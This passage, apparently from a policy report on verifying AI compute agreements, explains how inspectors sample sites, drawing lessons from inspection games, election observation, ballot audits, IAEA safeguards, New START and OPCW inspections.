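When inspectors target suspicious sites, they learn less about the others. If all 20 visits find no violations, only the ten random ones support a statistical conclusion about the other 190 sites, and they show only that, with 95% confidence, fewer than about 50 of those sites are in violation. A state that knows what arouses suspicion can also move its violation to a site that looks ordinary. Inspectors therefore have good reason to keep some random visits even when they have strong leads.

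Random visits can also improve later targeting by showing which kinds of site break the rules. *Risk Based Sampling*, a manual from the North American Plant Protection Organization (NAPPO), notes that plant inspectors have concentrated on keeping pests out and paid little attention to what they can learn about risk from inspections.

### When the state knows the plan

A state may choose a site to avoid inspectors, unlike pests in a box of fruit. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes inspection games from ordinary quality control on these grounds. An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector with limited resources faces an opponent who may break the rules and plans around the inspections. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection plan as one that makes compliance the opponent's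 best choice.

A basic version comes from Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*. A state that complies gets 0. If it cheats without being caught, it gains d, and if inspectors catch it, it loses b. Cheating is worse than complying when the chance of detection is greater than

d / (b + d)

If the gain and the penalty are equal, inspectors need more than a 50% chance of detecting a violation. If the penalty is nine times the gain, they need just over 10%.

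Now suppose there are two sites, A and B, and inspectors can visit only one. Undetected cheating is worth 6 to the state at A, the larger site, and 2 at B. The penalty is 6 at either site, and a visit always reveals a violation. The state's payoffs are:

| | Inspectors visit A | Inspectors visit B |
|---|---|---|
| State cheats at A | −6 | 6 |
| State cheats at B | 2 | −6 |
| State complies | 0 | 0 |

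If inspectors always visit A because it is more important, a state that knows this will cheat at B and gain 2. If they always visit B, it will cheat at A and gain 6. No fixed plan works, but a random one does. Suppose inspectors visit A with a probability of 60% and B with a probability of 40%. The state's average payoff from cheating is then:

at A: 0.6 × (−6) + 0.4 × 6 = −1.2

at B: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−6) = −1.2

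Either way, cheating is worse for the state than complying, even if it knows the percentages. Deterring cheating requires more than a 50% chance of a visit at A and more than a 25% chance at B, so any chance of visiting A between 50% and 75% would work. If the penalty were only 1, the required chances would be 86% at A and 67% at B. These add up to more than 100%, so inspectors with one visit could not deter cheating at both sites.

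The same reasoning applies to dividing visits between large and small sites. Avenhaus reports that inspectors should put more effort into groups where cheating is more profitable. If the gain from cheating at a large data centre equalled the penalty, visiting slightly more than half of the large sites would deter it, as long as the state could not predict which ones. Visiting all ten would use up visits that could deter cheating at small sites. Reducing the visits to small sites from 15 to ten would raise the penalty needed to deter cheating at one of them from about 12 times the gain to 18 times.

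These payoffs are invented, and no verifier could measure a government's real ones. The states might also know less about each other than the simple game assumes. McCann and Dahan (2025), in *Inspection Games with Incomplete Information and Heterogeneous Resources*, study a version in which neither side is sure of the other's resources.

Random selection is not always the best policy. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* finds that an inspector responsible for several parties should put all its effort into one, chosen at random, if each extra day of inspection adds more to the chance of detection than the day before. If each extra day adds less, the inspector should spread its effort over all of them, without random selection. For example, a team that needs a week to make sense of a data centre's records would do better to spend that week at one randomly chosen site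 than a day at each of seven.

Inspectors also have to keep making visits after the state starts complying. Avenhaus illustrates why with ticket checks on public transport. If all passengers pay, the transport company is tempted to save money by checking fewer of them, and then some stop paying. In the model's equilibrium, a fraction of passengers always cheats. The outcome is better if the inspector can commit in advance to a random plan. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that the inspected party will then comply for as long as any inspections remain. A treaty could create this commitment by fixing the number of visits and their probabilities and guaranteeing their funding. The probabilities can be public, but the state must not learn which sites inspectors have drawn until just before the visit.

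Even a well-designed inspection plan can fail if those being inspected can tell when a check is coming. In Munich in 1997, the city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors recovered only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus found that the rate of checks was roughly what the model recommended, and suggests that one reason for the loss was that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone. A state could similarly learn from visa applications or hotel bookings which data centre inspectors were about to visit.

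### A draw that neither side can rig

If the verifier draws the sites alone, the state may suspect it of picking them to spy on particular companies, but a state that draws them alone can leave out the ones it wants to hide. The two sides can use cryptography to draw the sites together, even if they distrust each other.

1. Both sides agree on a numbered list of the 200 sites and fix it.
2. Each side secretly picks a number from 1 to 200 at random.
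3. Each side locks in its number by giving the other a commitment, such as a sealed envelope or its digital equivalent.
4. Once both have exchanged commitments, they reveal their numbers and check them against the commitments.
5. They add the two numbers and subtract 200 if the total is above 200. The result is the site to inspect.

If the verifier picked 137 and the state picked 118, the total would be 255, and subtracting 200 would send inspectors to site 55. Neither side can control the result, because each must commit to a number before it learns the other's. For any number the state picks, the verifier's 200 possible numbers lead to 200 different sites, so every site is equally likely if the verifier picks at random. The same is true if the state picks at random, so each side needs to trust only its own random choice.

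The digital equivalent of an envelope uses a hash function, a public calculation that turns any text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the text or find a second text that gives the same code. If a side hashed only its number, the other side could calculate the codes for all 200 possibilities and see which one matched. Each side therefore adds a long string of random characters to its number before calculating the code, and reveals the number and the string at the end.

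The order in which the two sides reveal their numbers also matters. If the verifier goes first, the state can work out the site and refuse to reveal its own number if it dislikes the result. The agreement should count that refusal as a refused inspection. It would be better for the state to go first. The verifier could then work out the site, travel there and reveal its own number on arrival. The state would get no early warning, but it could still check that the draw was honest. The verifier would have to reveal every number by a deadline, even if it made no visit, so that it could not secretly discard draws it disliked.

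For 20 visits, the two sides can commit to a separate pair of numbers for each visit and draw again whenever a site comes up twice. In a stratified sample, they would hold separate draws for large and small sites.

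## What has election observation learned about samples?

Election observers can visit only some of a country's polling stations and choose them in two main ways. Citizen groups that want to check a result send observers to a random sample. Many international missions give each team an area and let the team decide where to go. Records of elections observed in these ways show how much the choice of sites can distort a conclusion and how people behave when they know observers may come.

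### Projecting a result from a sample

Citizen groups tried to check election counts in full before they turned to sampling. In 1986, a citizens' movement in the Philippines organised 500,000 people to try to collect the results from every polling station. The election commission declared that President Ferdinand Marcos had won with 53.6% of the vote, but the volunteers' tally from most of the stations showed that his opponent, Corazon Aquino, had won. Two years later, Chileans voted on whether General Augusto Pinochet should remain president. A citizens' committee thought it too hard to cover all 22,000 polling stations, so it used a statistical sample and correctly forecast that Pinochet had lost. Brothers, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Process and Results Verification for Transparency*, describe both cases and count nearly 170 elections in more than 50 countries where citizen groups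 have since used the method.

The method is the quick count described earlier, which many organisers call a parallel vote tabulation. WFD's *Understanding Parallel Vote Tabulation* (2025), a guide from the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body, sets out what it involves. In outline, a group takes these steps:

1. It obtains a complete list of polling stations and decides how precise the projection should be.
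2. It works out how many stations it needs and draws them at random.
3. It sends a trained observer to each one, without revealing beforehand which stations it has drawn.
4. Each observer watches the voting all day, stays for the count and reports that station's result.
5. Analysts check the reports for errors, project the national result and calculate a margin of error.
6. The group compares its projection with the official result.

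Peru's 2001 sample of 1,020 stations came from the following formula, which NDI uses to calculate the number of voters a sample should cover:

n = P(1 − P) / (E²/z² + P(1 − P)/N)

P is the share of the vote a candidate is expected to get. The Peruvian organisers used 0.5, the most cautious value, because they expected a close race. E is the margin of error they wanted, 0.0032, or 0.32 percentage points. z depends on the confidence level and is about 2.6 for 99%. N is the number of eligible voters, 14,570,774. The formula gives about 163,000 voters, or 1,020 stations at 160 voters per station. The size of the electorate hardly affects the sample size, since doubling it would have added fewer than 1,000 voters to the sample.

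The formula treats the 163,000 voters as if organisers had drawn each one separately, but neighbours at the same station often vote alike. WFD therefore warns that the calculation must allow for voters coming in clusters. It also advises calculating the margin after the results are in, because the margin depends mostly on how much the results vary from station to station. For stations of equal size, a simple version is:

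margin of error = z × s / √n

Here n is the number of stations and s is the standard deviation of a candidate's share across them, roughly the typical distance between one station's result and the average. If neighbours voted independently, chance alone would produce an s of about 4 percentage points for stations with 160 voters. With 1,020 stations, the margin at 99% confidence would then be 2.58 × 4 / √1020, or 0.32 points, as planned. But if s were 15 points, for example because support for the candidate differed between towns and villages, the margin would be 1.2 points.

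Suppose a candidate averages 52% in such a sample. The projection is then between 50.8% and 53.2%. An official result of 51.5% would be consistent with it, but 55% would suggest a problem with the official totals or with the sample. If the candidate averaged 51%, the range would extend below 50%, and the group could not name a winner. In Montenegro's 2006 independence referendum, for example, a local group with 200 observers in its sample found that the projected result was within the margin of error, announced that the vote was too close to call and asked citizens to wait for the official results.

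Observers at a random sample of polling stations can also measure how well officials ran the election. If 10% of the sampled stations opened late, about 10% of all stations probably did. But an accurate projection does not prove that an election was fair. Before Zimbabwe's 2013 election, the Zimbabwe Electoral Support Network, a citizen observation group, concluded that unequal voter registration, media bias and intimidation had already made a genuine result impossible. It still sent observers to a sample of stations, but decided not to release results, because confirming the count could have made a bad election look credible. The observers' reports showed widespread disenfranchisement of urban voters.

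### Observers who choose their own stations

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) sends election observers through its Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR). Under ODIHR's *Election Observation Handbook* (2010), mission staff draw up a plan that spreads teams of two across the country, in urban and rural areas. They keep the plan secret so that visits are unexpected. Each team chooses which polling stations to visit within a limited area, and in what order. A team can visit about ten stations on election day and should stay at each for 30 to 60 minutes.

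Each team fills in a form at every station it visits and rates the procedures as very bad, bad, good or very good. Most of ODIHR's reports give the percentage of stations with a negative rating. According to OSCE's *Short-term observers*, missions also use the forms to judge whether irregularities are isolated or systematic. Both uses depend on whether the visited stations resemble the rest.

Bader and Schmeets (2013), in *The Problem of Selection Bias in OSCE Election Observation Methodology*, tested this for four missions. Both had worked as OSCE observers, Schmeets as a statistical analyst on more than fifty missions. They divided the capital's share of all visits by its share of all polling stations, so a result of 2 means observers went there twice as often as they would have in a proportionate sample. They did the same for stations in the main town of an electoral district, using only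 districts that also had stations outside the main town.

| Election | Stations visited | Capital city | District centres, voting | District centres, counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armenia 2012 | 951 of 1,982 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Azerbaijan 2010 | 1,134 of 5,274 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Russia 2011 | 1,346 of 95,250 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Ukraine 2010 | 1,987 of 33,572 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 5.0 |

Bader and Schmeets date the Ukrainian election to 2010 in their text but to 2012 in their table of visits, so the number of stations visited may belong to a different mission.

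Russia had the largest distortion. Moscow had 3.5% of the country's polling stations but received 23.7% of the visits. Observers visited about one in 11 stations in Moscow and one in 90 elsewhere. They went to only 27 of Russia's 83 regions, so stations in the other 56 had no chance of a visit. Some of this was unavoidable, since the mission had 325 observers for the whole country, but it could have sent fewer of them to Moscow. In Armenia, the capital received more than its share of visits even though observers went to almost half of all stations.

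The teams' own choices added to the imbalance. Distances are shorter and roads better in towns, and the team's hotel is often there. After watching a count, observers have to go to the district election office, usually in the main town, to see officials add up the results from all the district's stations. Many teams saved time by watching a count near that office. In Ukraine, where a district could have several hundred stations but only a dozen or so in its main town, observers watched counts in the main towns five times as often as they would have in a proportionate sample.

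Data-centre inspectors could easily develop similar habits. Suppose that 20 of the 200 sites in the running example are near the capital and that inspectors make half of their 20 visits there. If the state puts ten violations at remote sites, inspectors have a 44% chance of finding at least one, compared with 66% if they draw all 20 sites at random. The state can gain this advantage without interfering with the inspection, just by noticing where inspectors tend to go.

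### How the choice of stations affects the verdict

Observing convenient polling stations can mislead if they differ from the others. In Russia in 2011, turnout and the ruling party's vote share were both 9.1% lower at stations in district centres than at those outside. Other research has linked high turnout and a high vote for the government to fraud, so Bader and Schmeets suspect that fraud was more common at the rural stations observers tended to miss.

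Analysts can partly correct for this by giving more weight to the types of station that observers visited too rarely. Bader and Schmeets illustrate the method with a mission that visits 600 urban and 400 rural stations. Observers give negative ratings to 30 of the urban stations and 70 of the rural ones, or 10% in total. But if only a fifth of the country's stations are urban, a proportionate sample of 1,000 would have 200 urban stations and 800 rural ones. At the same rates, 10 of the urban stations and 140 of the rural ones would get negative ratings, or 15% in total.

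The real corrections were smaller. In Russia, observers rated voting procedures negatively at 10.7% of stations in Moscow, 4.8% elsewhere and 6.3% overall. Weighting Moscow by its 3.5% share of stations lowers the overall figure to about 5.0%. The mission's preference for the capital made voting in Russia look somewhat worse. The gap between Moscow and the rest of Russia was the only statistically significant difference that Bader and Schmeets found in the four elections, whether they compared capitals with the rest of the country or urban stations with rural ones. *Is international election observation credible?* (Bader and Schmeets 2014), a later study of OSCE missions, again found strong selection bias but no significant effect on the overall percentage of stations with negative ratings.

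This is reassuring about the published percentages, but less so about observers' choices in general. Some of the comparisons had too little data to reveal even a large difference. In Armenia, observers gave the count a negative rating at 11.4% of the stations they watched in the capital and 23.5% elsewhere. Even this twofold difference was not statistically significant, because observers had watched only 120 counts. Reweighting also assumes that the visited stations in each group resemble the unvisited ones. It can reduce Moscow's influence on the result, but it can't supply information about 56 regions that no observer entered. It also can't correct for a government that learns where observers go and commits fraud elsewhere.

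The length of a visit may also affect what observers notice. In Russia, they gave negative ratings to 32.3% of the counts they watched but only 6.3% of their visits during voting. Counting may have been worse, but Bader and Schmeets point out that observers usually watch a whole count and only about half an hour of voting. In the terms used for data centres, q may be lower for a short visit. Missions could not fix this by choosing stations better, and an observer who stayed all day at one station would see fewer stations.

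Bader and Schmeets considered giving each team a random list of stations but thought this had obvious problems. Some stations would be far apart or hard to reach, and some teams would run out of time while others finished early. They preferred to choose a balanced set of districts in advance and let teams work within them. The objection to random lists is weaker for data centres, because inspectors who make 20 visits a year have time to reach a remote site, whereas an observer team has one day to visit ten stations.

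It is unclear whether ODIHR has changed its practice since this criticism. The latest edition of its handbook appears to be the sixth, which came out three years before the criticism. In the handbook for its own missions, the European Union (2025) instructs observers to follow mission staff's directions on which stations to choose and to visit no more than two at the same polling centre. An analyst then checks whether some regions, or urban or rural areas, are over-represented in the data. These rules make an unbalanced sample less likely, but they do not give every station a known chance of a visit.

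### Deterring fraud or moving it elsewhere

Election observers can change what they came to measure. The political scientist Susan Hyde compared Armenian polling stations that international observers visited with stations they did not. According to the *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods*, the observed stations were a random selection, and the opposition did worse at the stations without observers. Observers may have deterred officials from taking votes from the opposition. But the same report warns that their presence may have affected how people behaved, so fraud may not explain the difference.

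Hyde's comparison depends on the random selection. In Armenia's 2012 election, the ruling party's vote share was 12.9% lower in district centres than outside them. If observers had preferred district centres, the opposition would have done better at the stations they visited even if their presence had no effect. Studies of missions in which observers choose their own stations have to rule out this explanation. For example, *Does International Election Observation Deter and Detect Fraud?* (Schmeets and Bader, 2013) examined the OSCE's 2011 and 2012 missions to Russia and concluded only that observers may have deterred fraud to some degree.

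Selecting stations at random is not enough to show whether observers stopped fraud or moved it. Suppose a party plans ten false voter registrations in each of 100 areas of a constituency, and observers go to 25 of them. If the party gives up wherever it meets observers, the observed areas will have no false registrations and the other 75 will have ten each. If it instead moves the 250 registrations planned for the observed areas to the other 75, those will have about 13 each. A researcher comparing observed with unobserved areas would find a difference of ten in the first case and about 13 in the second. Observers would therefore seem more effective in the second case, even though they prevented no false registrations.

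To tell the two cases apart, researchers also need constituencies without observers, where the average would be ten false registrations per area. In the constituency with observers, the average would be 7.5 if the party had given up and ten if it had moved its efforts.

Ichino and Schündeln (2012), in *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, used this design during Ghana's 2008 voter registration. They randomly selected constituencies to receive observers, then randomly selected areas within them to observe. Registration grew less in constituencies with observers than in those without, so observers prevented some irregularities. Within the observed constituencies, growth was about one-sixth smaller in observed areas than in unobserved ones. But some of the registrations that observers deterred in those areas seem to have moved to nearby ones, so the one-sixth difference exaggerates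 the observers' overall effect.

*Electoral Fraud or Violence* (Asunka, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) studied Ghana's 2012 election, again with randomly assigned observers. Fraud and violence both fell at the polling stations with observers. But in areas that one party dominated, the party used its local network to move fraud to stations without observers, while in competitive areas party activists moved violence there instead.

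A state could do the same with computing work, and perhaps more easily, because it can send a model's weights to another data centre over a network. Election observers visit all their stations on the same day, but inspectors who visit 20 data centres one after another would have to leave visited sites in the draw, so that none becomes a safe place for violations for the rest of the year. This would only slightly reduce the chance of finding at least one of ten violating sites, from 66% to 64%.

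### Audits that continue until the evidence is strong enough

Groups that run parallel vote tabulations choose their sample size before election day, but election officials with access to the paper ballots can instead run a risk-limiting audit. They draw ballots at random and compare them with the announced result until the evidence meets a set standard. If it never does, they count all the ballots by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance they accept that the audit will confirm a wrong winner. For electronic voting, ODIHR recommends statistically sound manual recounts and a paper record that voters can check.

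One version uses a running score. Suppose the reported winner of a two-candidate election has 60% of the vote in the official result, and the risk limit is 5%. Officials start with a score of 1 and draw ballots one at a time, returning each to the pile so that every draw has the same odds. They multiply the score by 1.2 when a ballot is for the reported winner and by 0.8 when it is for the loser. These multipliers are the reported shares, 60% and 40%, divided by the 50% each candidate would have in a tie. When the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit, officials stop and confirm the winner.

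If the election was a tie, half of the ballots would multiply the score by 1.2 and half by 0.8, so on average each draw would leave it unchanged. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. If the reported winner actually lost, the chance is smaller still. Officials can therefore check the score after every ballot without exceeding the 5% limit. They could not do this with an ordinary statistical test, because each repetition would be another chance to pass by luck.

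If the official result is right, the number of ballots officials should expect to draw depends mainly on how close the election was:

| Winner's share of the vote | Average number of ballots drawn |
|---|---|
| 60% | about 150 |
| 55% | about 600 |
| 51% | about 15,000 |

These numbers are the same for a city and a country, because the audit is meant to detect an error large enough to change the winner. If the winner has 60% of a million votes, 100,000 of them would have to be miscounted to produce a tie. An agreement that forbids even one secret training run is more like an election decided by a single vote, where officials would have to count nearly every ballot.

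Inspectors could still set the standard first, as ballot audits do, and let it determine the number of visits. If the standard is a 90% chance of finding at least one of ten violating sites among 200, the number of visits needed rises from the 41 calculated earlier to nearly 60 when q is 0.7. If the inspectors' budget ran out after 20 visits, they would have to report that they had not met the standard. Unlike a ballot audit, this plan cannot finish early for a compliant state, because every clean visit adds a known amount of evidence and inspectors can calculate the total in advance.

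A full check is also a less dependable last resort for data centres than for elections. Election officials who are still in doubt can settle the matter by counting every paper ballot, provided nobody has tampered with them. Inspectors might not be able to afford visits to all 200 data centres, and even a full round could miss a training run that had already ended. Negotiators would therefore have to agree in advance on what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

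### Polling stations and data centres

The lessons about choosing sites apply directly to data centres, but four features of elections make sampling easier than it would be for AI.

Election officials need voters to find the polling stations. In all four countries that Bader and Schmeets studied, the authorities publish the address of every station, which let the researchers calculate what observers had missed. A government would gain few votes from a secret polling station unless it added the results to the official total, where observers could look for them, whereas a secret data centre is useful because nobody else knows about it.

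Polling stations are also numerous, so even Peru's 1% sample produced 1,020 results. Inspectors who visited 10% of 200 data centres would have only 20. They might want to estimate the average share of computing power that sites used for inference. If that share typically differed by 15 points between sites, their margin of error would be at least 8 points at 99% confidence, compared with 1.2 points for the 1,020 stations.

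Each station also produces a count that officials must add to a public total, which can expose fraud even at stations without observers. Suppose officials raise a candidate's share from 48% to 53% everywhere except at the 1,020 stations in the sample, where observers deter them. The observers will see only honest counts and project about 48%, but the official total will be about 53%. A data centre inspector who sees 20 compliant sites has no published national result to compare them with. If the state complies only where inspectors go, the sample will look the same as one from a fully compliant state.

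Voting and counting at a polling station usually take a single day, and an observer can be there for all of it. A data centre runs all year, so an inspector who spends three days there is present for less than 1% of the year and has to rely on records or equipment for the rest. Polling stations also admit representatives of rival parties, who have their own reasons to report fraud. Everyone who works in a data centre answers to its operator, so inspectors may be the only outsiders who see inside.

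## How do arms control inspectors choose what to examine?

Arms control inspectors also work in places where everyone answers to the operator. They make up for this by having the inspected party describe what it holds before they arrive, so they can check each thing they examine against a specific claim. IAEA inspectors do this with containers of nuclear material, and chemical weapons inspectors do it with factories. American and Russian inspectors did it with missiles.

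### Measuring containers of nuclear material

Most countries without nuclear weapons have agreed to put all their nuclear material under IAEA inspection, so the agency can check that none of it goes into weapons. Looking for secret facilities requires other methods. At a declared facility, the operator takes stock of its nuclear material and lists every batch, and inspectors sort the containers on the list into groups with similar contents. For each group, they decide how large a loss they need to detect and with what probability, use the formula explained earlier to calculate how many containers to measure, and pick that many at random.

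Inspectors usually look for a loss of one "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as roughly the amount of material that could be enough for a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. For plutonium, this is 8 kg. For uranium, the agency counts only uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. The significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 if it makes up at least 20% of the uranium, and 75 kg if it makes up less. The agency usually sets the detection probability at 20%, 50% or 90%.

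Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, work through an example with four groups of plutonium containers. The largest group has 94 containers, each with a declared content of about 3.5 kg. To get 8 kg, a state would have to take plutonium from at least three of them. For a 90% chance of detection, the formula gives:

94 × (1 − 0.1^(1/3)) ≈ 50.4

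In the example, inspectors round this up and measure 51 containers, more than half of the group. They check 48 with a rough method and three with a precise one.

They need both because a state could also take a little plutonium from every container. If it took 85 grams from each of the 94, it would have its 8 kg, but each container would be only 2.4% short. The rough method has a typical error of 3.76%, and inspectors flag a container only if the reading falls below the declared amount by more than three times that, or about 11%. A loss of 2.4% would nearly always escape. The precise method has a typical error of 0.54%, so it flags readings that are more than 1.6% too low and would catch the same loss about 94% of the time. The formulas used by Bevill and colleagues give these chances of detecting the loss of 8 kg:

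| How the state takes 8 kg | Loss from each container | 51 rough measurements | 48 rough and three precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| From three containers | 76% | 91% | 91% |
| From all 94 containers | 2.4% | 33% | over 99% |

Precise measurements often require laboratory analysis, which is slow and expensive, so it helps that three are enough.

The wide margin for error limits false alarms. A container holding exactly the declared content would produce a reading this low about once in 740 measurements, so an honest operator would face at least one false alarm in about 7% of inspections of this group. When inspectors find an apparent shortfall, the agency can calculate a follow-up sample.

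### When a state cheats in an unexpected way

The 91% in the table is based on the assumption that the state takes all 8 kg from one group of containers and takes the same amount from each container it opens. A state that wanted to avoid detection would have no reason to do either.

Another group in the example has 23 small containers with 0.4 kg of plutonium each, and inspectors measure only three of them. If the state emptied two of the large containers and three of the small ones, it would have 8.2 kg. Inspectors would miss both large containers 21% of the time and all three small ones 64% of the time, so their chance of detecting the theft would fall to about 87%. Bevill and colleagues searched all four groups for the mix that inspectors would be least likely to detect, and found one that lowers their chance to 84.6%.

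Taking unequal amounts can help the state even more. Suppose it empties two of the 94 large containers and takes the last kilogram it needs from the other 92, 11 grams from each. Inspectors would again miss the two empty containers 21% of the time, and the 0.3% loss from each of the others would usually be too small for even the precise method to detect. With the same 51 measurements, the chance of detection would be about 81%.

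Researchers can explore such strategies by simulating inspections. *Stochastic Approach to Inspection Evaluation* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that estimates the detection probability by repeatedly drawing containers at random from a population in which some have lost material and simulating the measurements. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021) reports on a similar program, which its developers first checked against the IAEA's calculations. When they tested the assumption of equal losses, the results suggested that measurements aimed at partial losses are effective in some situations and less so in others, with no simple pattern. They also questioned the assumption that instrument errors follow a bell curve. To see how a real detector behaves, experimenters removed the plates of reactor fuel elements step by step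 and measured what remained, and the developers put these results into the simulation. This work was at an early stage, but it gives inspectors a way to find which kinds of cheating their sampling plan handles badly.

The significant quantity is also disputed. An advisory group proposed the agency's values in 1977 as provisional guidelines. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) argues that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too high, because a skilled weapons designer could make a small nuclear explosive with about 1 kg of plutonium. If the agency adopted 1 kg, inspectors in the example would have to measure 85 of the 94 containers to have a 90% chance of noticing the loss, because a state could take that much from a single container.

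Cochran also criticises the IAEA's detection deadlines. The agency estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into weapon parts in seven to ten days, but its goal was to detect the loss of such material within a month. Cochran adds that even ten days would leave too little time for diplomacy to stop the state.

### Declarations before a surprise visit

Taking stock works well for material that stays in place, but containers move in and out of a working plant all year. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at a facility with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. A plant that was missing containers could use that time to borrow replacements from another plant. To prevent this, the agency can inspect both plants at once or carry out short-notice inspections on randomly chosen dates.

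A surprise visit is more informative if the operator has already put on record what inspectors should find. With a mailbox declaration, the operator sends data on its deliveries, production and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox, often daily. Inspectors who arrive unannounced can compare the plant with the latest entry. The operator has to file each entry before it knows whether anyone will check it, so it can't tell the truth only when inspectors are coming. The IAEA combines mailbox declarations with surprise visits at plants that make reactor fuel.

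*Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) sets out how the agency could use the mailbox approach at plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges. Two researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States had first proposed this in 1984. The uranium arrives and leaves in large steel cylinders. The operator would have to declare each cylinder and keep it on site for an agreed time, so that inspectors had a chance to weigh and measure it. The longer the operator holds cylinders, the fewer visits inspectors need. For a 50% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity, Boyer and colleagues pair six visits a year with a holding time of 32 days, 10 visits with 20 days, 14 visits with 14 days, or 18 visits with 11 days. Each pair multiplies to about 200 days, so a cylinder has roughly an even chance of still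 being there when inspectors come. Operators dislike long holding times and the agency dislikes frequent trips, so Boyer and colleagues favour 10 to 14 visits a year.

How long evidence stays at a plant depends on when the plant receives deliveries and ships products. A plant that ships in bursts leaves inspectors with much more to check in some weeks than in others, so *Detection probabilities for random inspection in variable flow situations* (1994) calculates the probability of detection for realistic schedules.

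Boyer and colleagues also consider an operator that secretly enriches extra uranium, which is closer to a forbidden training run than a missing container is. In their example, the operator has 20% more capacity than it declared and uses it to produce one significant quantity in 19 days. During that time, undeclared cylinders are connected to the machines, where inspectors could see them. The operator stops for the 14 days of the annual stocktaking, which leaves 351 days on which it might cheat. With r random visits, the chance of detection is:

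1 − (1 − 19/351)^r

Inspectors need 13 visits for a 50% chance of detection. They would need fewer if the operator used less of its capacity, because the undeclared cylinders would then have to stay connected for longer. Boyer and colleagues also propose using cameras to record anyone removing cylinders between the announcement of a visit and the inspectors' arrival at the machines. Under an arrangement from the 1980s, operators of centrifuge plants already have to let inspectors into the machine halls within two hours.

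The same calculation applies to the illustrative training run, which uses 10,000 chips for 30 days. If inspectors could recognise the run only while it was in progress, they would need to make nine random visits a year to that data centre for a 50% chance of catching it, and 27 for a 90% chance. If the developer used half as many chips for 60 days, inspectors would need 13 visits for a 90% chance. Inspecting all 200 sites 27 times a year would take 5,400 visits.

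A holding rule would make far more difference. Suppose operators had to keep records of every job for six months after it ended, and inspectors could recognise the forbidden run from those records. Evidence would then exist for about 210 days, and three random visits a year to each site, or 600 visits across all 200 sites, would give a better than 90% chance of detection. The calculation assumes that the operator can't falsify or delete the records, whereas inspectors at an enrichment plant can weigh the physical cylinders.

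### Counting warheads under New START

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Each side could inspect up to 18 of the other's declared facilities a year, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*. The two governments also exchanged large amounts of data.

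Under New START, the United States and Russia told each other how many warheads each missile carried. In one type of inspection, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, inspectors could choose one missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to protect their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. A count that differed from the declared number would have exposed a violation immediately.

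Under the treaty's protocol, inspectors gave notice of a visit but named the base only after they had entered the country. The host then had to stop moving missiles at that base until the inspectors arrived. Every missile also had a unique identifier, so the host could not present one missile as another.

A few counts could reveal a lot because a useful violation would have involved many missiles. Suppose that a state had 700 deployed missiles and no bombers, and secretly added 155 warheads, a tenth of its limit, by putting one extra on each of 155 missiles. A count on a randomly chosen missile would find an extra warhead 22% of the time, and ten counts would find at least one 92% of the time. If the state instead put three extra warheads on each of 52 missiles, ten counts would have a 54% chance of finding one. A missile can carry only so many warheads, which limits how few missiles the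 state could use. Inspectors were also free to choose missiles they found suspicious, which could improve their chances.

Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in early 2023, and Russia stopped sending data and notifications. The United States responded in kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Without current declarations, inspectors would have had little to compare a missile with even if they could have visited. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations on new limits that month, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two sides had agreed to keep talking and to develop a successor.

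### Choosing chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and opens much of the civilian chemical industry to inspection. States declare their plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sorts them by what they make. The convention's Schedule 1 lists the most dangerous chemicals, such as nerve agents. Schedules 2 and 3 list chemicals with more civilian uses that could still contribute to a weapon. A fourth category covers plants that make other organic chemicals.

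OPCW (2025) reports these numbers for 2024:

| Type of plant | Plants liable to inspection | Inspections | Share inspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |
| Total | 5,072 | 200 | 4% |

The OPCW inspects a stratified sample of sites that concentrates on the most dangerous chemicals. It selects plants in the last two categories at random, with odds that depend partly on how many plants a country has declared. If a site belongs to more than one category and inspectors have already visited it under one set of rules, the OPCW treats it as previously inspected in the random draw, which makes another visit less likely. Member states discussed how to assess risk when choosing Schedule 2 plants to inspect.

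The IAEA starts with a loss it wants to detect, then calculates how many containers to measure. The OPCW's member states instead set the number of inspections in the organisation's budget. OPCW inspectors carried out 241 industrial inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, about 80 a year in 2020 and 2021, 160 in 2022, 196 in 2023 and 200 in 2024.

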